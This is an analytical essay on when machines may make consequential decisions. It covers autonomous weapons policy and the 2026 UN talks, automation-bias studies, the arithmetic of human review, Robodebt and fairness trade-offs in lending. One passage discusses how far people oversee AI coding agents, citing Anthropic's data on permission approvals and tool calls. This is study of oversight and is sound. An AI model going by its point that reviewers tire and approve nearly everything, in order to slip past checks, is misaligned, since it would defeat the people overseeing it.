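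Sometimes a person cannot review each decision, and refusing to use the machine could lead to more deaths. Nobody could approve every steering decision a driverless car makes, for example. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and Tasioulas cites an estimate that driverless cars could reduce accidents by up to 90%. That estimate may be far too high, but if the cars achieved even half that reduction, a government that banned them just to keep people driving would be allowing a great many deaths.

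The moral case for using a machine depends partly on the human alternative. Tasioulas distinguishes between what humans could achieve in principle and what they are likely to achieve. A robot doctor that is worse than a good human doctor may still be valuable to a village that has no doctor, and he thinks it would be perverse to withhold it for the sake of a service the villagers will probably never get. Withholding a machine is therefore wrong when it would leave people seriously worse off than they would be with the machine, and they can't get or don't want the human alternative. But the alternative can change, and a health ministry that could train more doctors might use the robot as an excuse not to.

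These arguments don't settle the student's case. A cheap and consistent program may be the better way to find absent students, but the university can afford to hear students before removing them, and most would probably want to be heard.

### The decision to kill in war

If any decision should be off limits to machines in principle, it is the decision to kill someone. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets using sensor data and target characteristics that people defined beforehand. Its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose remote operator chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

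The argument from judgement is strong in war. The law of war requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Proportionality resembles Dancy's example of negligence, because no formula determines how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such assessments. But if a machine might learn to recognise negligence from cases, it might in principle learn to judge proportionality too, and this objection would weaken as machines improved.

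Explanation serves a different purpose in war, because someone killed in a strike can't appeal the decision. Relatives and courts may still need to know the reasons for the strike, and a commander needs to know them beforehand so that she can stop a bad one.

If an autonomous weapon's judgement is good, the remaining reason for human review is respect for the people it might kill. A UNESCO report that Tasioulas discusses rejects autonomous weapons on the principle that machines should not make life-or-death decisions about humans, because delegating the decision to kill is an affront to human dignity. Tasioulas is more cautious, allowing that the benefits might sometimes justify sacrificing even a weighty value.

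The principle that dignity requires somebody to consider each victim would also rule out some ordinary weapons. A gunner who fires a shell at a map reference never sees the people it kills, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Armies used both long before they had computers. A defender of the principle can accept that mines violate it, but argue that with a shell, a person at least chose to attack that place at that time. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon over one hillside for ten minutes has done much the same. The two cases differ in how much the commander knows about who is likely to be there, and the commander knows less as the area grows and the hours pass.

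The principle is harder to defend if a weapon would kill half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battle. There is no good public evidence that such a weapon exists. If it did, an army that refused to use it would have to tell some families that their children died so that a person could make the decision. Respect would still be a real reason not to use the weapon, but it is hard to see why that reason should outweigh any number of lives. The claim that machines must never decide to kill, whatever the benefit, therefore remains unproven.

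A treaty doesn't have to rest on such a strong claim, because governments can ban a weapon for being too dangerous in practice. Better technology would resolve some objections to autonomous weapons but not others.

| Objection | Would a better weapon answer it? |
|---|---|
| It mistakes civilians for fighters or misjudges proportionate harm | Yes, if realistic trials showed that it did at least as well as trained soldiers |
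| Its errors fall more heavily on some groups | Yes, with better data and separate checks for each group |
| The commander can't predict what it will strike | Partly; she would also need tight limits on area and time |
| An enemy could trick it into hitting the wrong people | Partly, because the enemy's methods would improve too |
| Armed groups and criminals could get hold of it | No; a better weapon would be more useful to them |
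| Nobody who understands what death means decides on this person's death | No |

### A ban, regulation or both

The best-known campaigners want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The prohibition on targeting humans could still be justified even if engineers one day made the weapons predictable. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position and would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots call for a binding protocol along these lines in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons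 Threat* (2026).

The United States relies on its own rules and on the existing law of war. Its policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The main text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

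The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this phrase requires a human to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without a person in the loop for each attack. The Pentagon kept the wording from the 2012 version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify it. Vagueness has some advantages for a military that uses many kinds of weapon, since the judgement that suits a missile defence system may not suit a drone hunting for individual soldiers. But it also means that two officers can read the same sentence and disagree about whether a person must approve a strike.

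The directive does require other checks, including one senior review before a weapon enters formal development and another before the military fields it, though the deputy secretary can waive either in cases of urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive does not cover mines or autonomous cyber capabilities, according to the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, so it would not apply to an autonomous program that shuts down a hospital's power, even if patients died.

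These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but it also requires systems that people can monitor and correct. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the short deadline. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trigger such incidents to turn host countries against American forces. The deadline passed in early September, and no updated text seems to have become public by late November.

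In April, the Pentagon approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. People would then be "on the loop", monitoring the system, instead of "in the loop", approving each action. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so this can be consistent with the revision's description of future systems.

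Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). So a supplier can refuse to take part but can't stop the military from looking for another one.

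Anyone who prefers national rules to a treaty also has to show that officials follow those rules. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo, which has less force than a directive. Still, the office that teaches staff about them had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

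### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. A group of government experts had also agreed on possible elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

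The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the morning of 21 November. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty. Russia obstructed tighter limits by drawing out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

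The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that states will decide only at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, but the convention has no protocol on which of them an army may not use.

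## How often does human review catch a machine's mistakes?

The case for human review of a decision, whether about a student's place or a military strike, assumes that the reviewer will notice when the machine is wrong. How often reviewers do so varies between experiments. In one large trial, they caught 82% of simple slips but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules. Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so adding them can increase the number of wrong decisions.

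### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe two forms in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In an error of commission, someone acts on bad advice, like a bank clerk who confirms a block on an honest customer's card because the program proposed it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A clerk who sees only the proposed blocks can't correct an omission, because she never sees the fraudulent payments the program missed.

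The bias can grow as a system improves. Suppose the clerk spends two minutes on each case and works seven hours a day, which comes to 210 cases. If the program is wrong 10% of the time, she gets about 21 wrong answers a day, and each one reminds her to look closely. At 1% she gets about two a day, and at 0.1% about one a week. By then, careful checking has almost always led to the same answer as a quick glance, and she has other work to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are also bad at watching passively for long periods.

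Some experiments support this. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. However, automation with varying accuracy may keep people alert because it is unpredictable as well as because it is wrong more often, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

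A more accurate machine can be worth having even if its reviewers pay less attention. If errors fall from 500 a day to 100, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%, the number that get through drops from 200 a day to 70. But anyone who approved the new machine assuming that reviewers would still catch 60% would have underestimated how many errors get through.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

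### Which errors reviewers find

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure attributed to an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus.

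Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a definition set for the task, although those definitions were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. Most workers (79%) also rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

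The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was only 75 pence, and most workers had little chance of winning it, so a better reward might have done more. But Beck and colleagues suspect that many workers were already trying hard and found the task too difficult, in which case no reward would have helped.

Seeing three correct figures first didn't make workers less careful either. This is mildly reassuring, but a ten-screen task can't reproduce the effect of six months of correct answers on a clerk.

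Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer figures altogether. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did and were more accurate overall, but they rejected more correct figures too. Four of the seven figures that counted towards these results were wrong. Scepticism helps when most of the machine's answers are wrong, but it could do more harm than good when 99% of them are right.

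The experiment also had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it can't show how many errors workers missed because they trusted the machine and how many they would have made anyway.

### Whether trained people do better

Online workers who want to finish quickly may not behave as a doctor or a loan officer would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks. Most of the evidence came from people who had no stake in the answer or were doing unfamiliar work.

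A comparison by Kahn and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022 and who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

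In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and members of the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

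Military training may not explain the difference, because the researchers did not assign anyone to receive it and the groups differed in other ways. They took the test three years apart, and people had far more experience of AI by 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, whereas the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment allows for practice scores, but it can't remove every such difference. The cadets also were not serving officers making real decisions about whom to attack.

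The cadets were less easily misled, but they were no better at using good advice. Kahn and colleagues classed about 45% of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion, meaning that the participant did not switch to correct advice. They concede that some of these participants may have been confident in their first answer.

Real decisions are harder to study, because researchers can't fairly give some applicants a worse score for an experiment. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. During the 2022 admissions cycle, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications.

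Where the models disagreed, officers admitted applicants 0.42 percentage points more often when they saw the higher score, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But the university admitted only 5.4% of applicants, so a one-point effect would change an average applicant's chances by nearly a fifth.

This experiment tested whether scores swayed officers. It could not test whether officers caught mistakes, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell from their design whether officers weighed the scores sensibly or largely ignored them. If officers ignored them, the scores did little harm or good. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and officers may respond differently to a program that recommends rejection.

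Lee and colleagues summarise other studies of real decisions, in which experts sometimes corrected a machine and sometimes made matters worse. Staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a recommendation when the risk score they saw was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. After a Kentucky reform gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score, they overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

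Gaube and colleagues cite a 2019 study of pretrial risk assessments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen as evidence that people overseeing a system can introduce errors and biases of their own. In laboratory work from 2021, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. A judge who sees such a score might predict reoffending more accurately and still make a worse decision, for example by giving too little weight to the defendant's liberty.

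### Ten thousand decisions a day

The effect of review depends on how many decisions were wrong to begin with. Suppose an online marketplace uses a program to decide which listings to remove. The program makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 1%, or 100, are wrong. Staff spend two minutes reviewing each decision, which takes 333 hours a day, or the work of about 48 people. They correct 30% of the errors, or 30, but wrongly overturn 1% of the sound decisions, or 99.

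The company begins the day with 100 wrong decisions. Reviewers fix 30 of them and miss the other 70. They also change 1% of the 9,900 sound decisions to wrong ones, which adds 99 errors, so the company ends the day with 169 wrong decisions.

Neither of the reviewers' rates is especially pessimistic. Workers in the emissions experiment caught about 30% of the errors that required them to understand the rules, and they rejected some correct figures far more than 1% of the time. Overturning one sound decision in a hundred would look like good work to most managers, but it does so much damage here because there are 99 sound decisions for every wrong one.

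The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing at a time. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Change | Errors fixed | Sound decisions spoiled | Net gain or loss | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 99 | 69 worse | 333 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of errors | 90 | 99 | 9 worse | 333 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 0.1% of sound decisions | 30 | 10 | 20 better | 333 |
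| The program is wrong 5% of the time | 150 | 95 | 55 better | 333 |
| A second person spends ten minutes on each proposed change, and stops 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones | 27 | 20 | 7 better | 355 |
| Staff review only the 500 most doubtful decisions, which include 60 of the errors | 18 | 4 | 14 better | 17 |

Training reviewers to spot more errors would not make this arrangement worthwhile. Even if they caught all 100 errors, they would still wrongly overturn 99 correct decisions, so the company would have paid for 333 hours of work for a net gain of one correct decision.

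It helps much more if reviewers spoil fewer sound decisions. The company could require reviewers to name the evidence for each change. In the emissions experiment, requiring similar extra work made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so the company would probably fix fewer than 30 errors. The requirement could still be worthwhile when almost every decision is sound.

Review also helps more when the program is worse, but that is no reason to prefer a worse program, because with an error rate of 5% the company would still end the day with 445 wrong decisions after review. At the reviewers' original rates, review reduces wrong decisions only if the program's error rate is above about 3.2%. A company that improves its program should therefore check whether reviewing every decision still makes sense.

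Reviewing only doubtful decisions saves the most time, and the company could spend much longer on each of the 500 decisions. This works only if something in the data marks a decision as doubtful. Reviewers never see the other 40 errors, because those decisions weren't marked.

Counting decisions gives every error equal weight. If the 30 errors that reviewers fix are listings for counterfeit medicine, and the 99 they introduce only delay sales of second-hand lamps, the original arrangement may be well worth keeping. For it to be worth keeping, each error fixed would have to matter, on average, at least 3.3 times as much as each error introduced, before counting the cost of staff.

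### Why approval rates say so little

Managers often look at the share of a machine's proposals that their staff approve. In the marketplace, the reviewers change 129 decisions and approve 98.7%. Perfect reviewers would approve 99%, and reviewers who accepted everything unread would approve 100%. These rates are so close that managers couldn't reliably use them to tell good reviewers from bad ones.

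Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and warns that so many requests lead people to stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many requests users should have refused, or whether they refused the right ones. Careful users would approve about 93% of requests if about that share were harmless, but the same rate would be alarming if a third were dangerous.

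A company can learn more by planting errors. Beck and colleagues suggest placing deliberately altered cases throughout a task to see whether people detect them. The marketplace could add 20 listings a day that it knows the program has judged wrongly, count how many the reviewers catch, and reverse any harmful result before it reaches a customer. It would also need to include decisions it had carefully confirmed were correct, because reviewers who overturned everything would catch every planted error. As a further benefit, reviewers who know about the planted cases may check more carefully.

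Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use has a similar limitation, because it measured how often people were involved, not how many mistakes they caught. Its figure of 73% of tool calls with a person in the loop is also an upper bound. When Anthropic checked its model's classifications by hand, it found that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement.

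People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but a long task also gives a mistake more time to spread before anyone notices it.

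As users gain experience, they let Claude Code do more without approval but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input even if they weren't watching more closely. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction or because they became less inclined to correct it, though the higher success rate supports the first explanation.

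Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions. It argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The marketplace example supports that argument, but Anthropic's data can't establish it without a count of the harmful actions users missed. Most of the evidence also comes from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Checking an agent's legal advice may take as much expertise as writing it.

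### Green's criticism of oversight policies

People often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green criticised this approach in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). According to Lee and colleagues' summary, he argues that such requirements have repeatedly helped to legitimise systems whose underlying problems nobody had fixed.

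This could happen at the marketplace. Suppose sellers complain about the 100 wrong decisions a day, and a regulator orders the company to have a person review every decision. The company hires 48 people and reports that it has complied. It now makes 169 wrong decisions a day, and it has less reason to repair the program because a person checks each decision. If a seller sues, the company may blame the reviewer who had two minutes to look at her listing. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

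Green's criticism is persuasive against rules that require a reviewer without requiring evidence that the reviewer helps, but it doesn't show that review is useless. The child welfare staff did detect many bad scores, and removing those staff because other reviewers fail would make that service worse. A regulator could instead make the company measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce before the company can rely on them as a safeguard. The regulator should also ask whether the program is good enough to use, since even excellent reviewers don't justify using a program that is wrong half the time.

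Human review may also do more to show people respect than to improve accuracy. A university that gives students hearings for that reason shouldn't cite the hearings as evidence that its software is accurate.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers can correct a machine only if they have enough time, the right information, the authority to overrule it and a reason to use that authority. Gaube and colleagues set out similar conditions and add that reviewers must be able to notice and interpret the information on the screen.

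Time is the easiest condition to check. A manager can divide staff hours by the number of cases to find how long reviewers have for each one. Two minutes is too little for a case that takes twenty minutes to understand. But in the emissions experiment, people who spent longer on the task not only caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Reviewers need information that the machine lacked or misread. The university clerk, who had only an attendance figure, did not have it. Reviewers also have to understand what they see, as the 31% result shows. Companies often hope that the AI's explanations will help reviewers understand, but Gaube and colleagues report that explanations have had limited success and don't guarantee that people will intervene reliably.

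Reviewers need practical as well as formal authority to overrule a machine. A clerk who must write a report and wait for her manager's approval to lift a block will lift fewer blocks, and will leave some in place that she should lift. Child welfare staff overruled bad scores even though they needed approval, so this obstacle doesn't always stop reviewers. Sharing the job between several people can also weaken authority. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that each would leave the problem to the other.

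The last condition is the easiest for employers to undermine. A reviewer whose boss counts cases per hour has a reason to approve, because approval is usually the quickest way to finish a case. She has another reason if she must explain disagreeing with the program but not agreeing with it. An employer can instead judge her on planted cases, including sound decisions that she should leave alone, and protect her from criticism when she disagrees reasonably but turns out to be wrong.

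Some systems can't meet these conditions. Nobody can review a card payment in the second before the program refuses it, and Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact. People can still look for patterns across many decisions, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Suppose 60 of the marketplace's 100 daily errors come from a rule that misclassifies antique kitchen knives as weapons. Reviewers checking listings one at a time would correct about 18 of those errors each day, but the rule would keep producing them. An analyst who grouped the sellers' complaints by product could find the rule in an afternoon, and an engineer could then correct it for every later listing.

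## When may software refuse someone a job, a loan or a benefit?

Software may refuse someone if it has the right facts, applies a lawful rule that fits the case, and leaves the person a way to have a mistake corrected before it does serious harm. These conditions apply to each refusal, but thousands of refusals together can also be unjust in ways that can't be seen from any one of them. The program might make more mistakes about one group than another, or so many organisations might use it that a person it rejects is refused everywhere.

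### From the application to the letter

Suppose a nurse applies online for a loan of €5,000 and the lender refuses her nine seconds later. Her credit record shows an unpaid phone bill, which she had disputed because she had already cancelled the contract, but the phone company reported it anyway. A model uses this record to estimate that she has a 10% chance of defaulting. The lender earns €400 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €4,000 on one that she doesn't, so it breaks even when the chance of default is about 9.1%, and it uses that figure as its cut-off. The nurse is above the cut-off, so the program sends her a letter saying that she did not meet the lender's criteria.

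| Step | What happened | Who could have intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The phone company reported a disputed bill | Staff at the credit agency, by asking whether the customer accepted the debt |
| Training | Developers defined "default" and trained the model on past borrowers | The developers, by testing for whom the model was often wrong |
| Score | The model calculated a 10% risk | Nobody, in the time available |
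| Cut-off | Managers chose 9.1% | The managers, by sending scores near the line to a loan officer |
| Letter | The program sent a standard refusal | A loan officer beforehand, or a complaints officer afterwards if the letter had mentioned the bill |

Without the bill, the model would have put her risk at 6% and she would have got the loan. People could have stepped in at every stage except the calculation, but most of them would have had to act before she applied.

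The developers' choices are the easiest to overlook. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer who wants software to find good employees and must first define "good". If the employer chooses "rarely late", the program will mark down people who live far from work, even if they do the job better. Those people may be poorer and more often from immigrant families. He also describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, trained a program on its past admissions decisions. The program unfairly rejected women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the staff it learned from had done so.

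The nurse's refusal rests on a factual error. But even when a score correctly puts the risk of default at 10%, nine in ten such applicants would repay. If the lender refuses a hundred of them, it turns away about ninety good customers, who would have earned it €36,000, to avoid ten defaults that would have cost €40,000. A private lender can reasonably base decisions about its own money on such probabilities, but a benefits office can't, because the law entitles each claimant to a definite sum, regardless of what similar people usually earn.

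The nurse might have other complaints besides the mistake. The program might wrongly refuse members of her ethnic group more often than others, which she couldn't discover from her own letter. She can't contest the refusal if nobody tells her about the phone bill. And if every other lender buys the same score, she can't get credit anywhere. Correcting her record would fix the mistake and probably let her borrow elsewhere, but it wouldn't fix any unequal treatment of her group, and the next applicant would get the same uninformative letter.

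### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it said it had overpaid. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

The Robodebt scheme compared the earnings people reported to the benefits office each fortnight with the annual earnings their employers reported to the tax office. When the two didn't match and the person supplied nothing further, the program spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that this use of "income averaging" was neither accurate nor lawful.

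Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then gives up work to study and claims a benefit for the other thirteen fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The program spreads her A$26,000 income evenly over the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400 (a simplified rule), the program calculates that she was overpaid A$300 in each of the thirteen fortnights she claimed, and bills her for A$3,900 even though she owes nothing. The Conversation quotes a former student to whom almost exactly this happened.

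Before Robodebt, the department used mismatches only to select about 20,000 files a year for staff to examine. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in the calculation and notification of debts during the main online phase (quoted in AIhub, 2023). An officer who opened the woman's file could have seen that she had claimed the benefit for only half the year.

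Recipients found these notices very hard to contest. The letters did not explain the basis of the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so people couldn't tell whether it was wrong. To disprove it, they needed payslips that might be six years old. If they did nothing, the government could pass the debt to collectors or take it out of their tax refund.

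Some people appealed, and the tribunal that heard benefits cases rejected income averaging many times. The scheme still continued until November 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. A right of appeal therefore needs someone who will change the rule when the same appeal keeps succeeding.

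In 2021 an Australian federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). *Judge brands Robodebt "shame"* (HR Career) reports that the government collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Murphy approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, another judge set that settlement aside and approved a new one in June 2026 (Federal Court of Australia, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The new settlement adds A$548.5 million and brings the government's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion (The New Daily, 2026).

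Clerks whom the department had told to average incomes would have produced the same false debts as Robodebt, because the fault lay in the rule. But they would have worked much more slowly. At 20,000 files a year, the department would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and the tribunal's objections would have had time to take effect. The commission's message, which a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up as "There should have been a human in the loop", is therefore only partly right.

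The commission recommended a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Publication would have helped most, since any statistician or welfare lawyer who read the averaging rule could have spotted the problem. Robodebt ran on fixed rules and was not AI in any ordinary sense, so a law that applied only to AI would not have covered it.

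### Why equal treatment can produce unequal mistakes

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but not for people with irregular pay. The Conversation cites official figures for 2014 showing that pay varied from one period to the next for about 53% of Australian casual workers. Robodebt applied averaging to everybody and made most of its mistakes about people in insecure work.

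A program can make unequal mistakes even when its scores are equally reliable for each group. This came to light in the argument over COMPAS, the reoffending program that wrongly labelled black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same thing for both, because similar shares of black and white defendants with that score went on to reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed how both sides could be right. Applied to loans, her equation is:

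FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses. ("Positive" here means that the program predicts a default.)
- p is the share of the group who would default if they got a loan.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who really would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves by mistake.

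Suppose a lender's program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for two groups, one with a default rate of 50% and the other with 20%. These default rates are far higher than most lenders see, but they keep the arithmetic simple. By the equation, the program refuses 20% of good borrowers in the first group (1 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 5% in the second (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8), so a good borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be refused.

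An example with a thousand applicants from each group shows why. In the first group, 500 would default, and the program refuses 400 of them. If those 400 make up 80% of all refusals in the group, the program also refuses 100 of the 500 good borrowers. In the second group, 200 would default, and the program refuses 160 of them and 40 of the 800 good borrowers. In both groups, the program refuses one good borrower for every four defaulters. But the first group has more defaulters and fewer good borrowers, so the program refuses 20% of its good borrowers, compared with 5% in the second group.

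The lender can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up equality on another measure. It could bring the first group's rate down to 5% by refusing just 25 of its good borrowers. To keep 80% of its refusals in that group correct, it could then refuse only 100 of the 500 defaulters and would have to lend to the other 400. If it instead kept refusing 400 defaulters, 94% of its refusals in the first group would be correct but still only 80% in the second, so a refusal would indicate a different risk of default in each group. The lender could also equalise the rates at 20% by refusing 160 good borrowers in the second group instead of 40, but this would help nobody.

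The conflict disappears if the groups have the same default rate or the program never makes a mistake. Otherwise somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and in my example both are reasonable to ask for. An honest applicant cares most about the chance of being wrongly refused. A lender cares about how far it can trust a score, and so does an applicant who wants the same evidence to count equally for everyone.

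But lenders can't use the equation to justify every gap. A better program makes the gap smaller. If PPV rose to 0.95 in both groups, the lender would wrongly refuse about 4% of good borrowers in one and 1% in the other. The default rates may also mislead, because people who pay higher interest are more likely to default. A group that lenders have overcharged for years will therefore look riskier than it would have been on fair terms.

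### Mobley v. Workday

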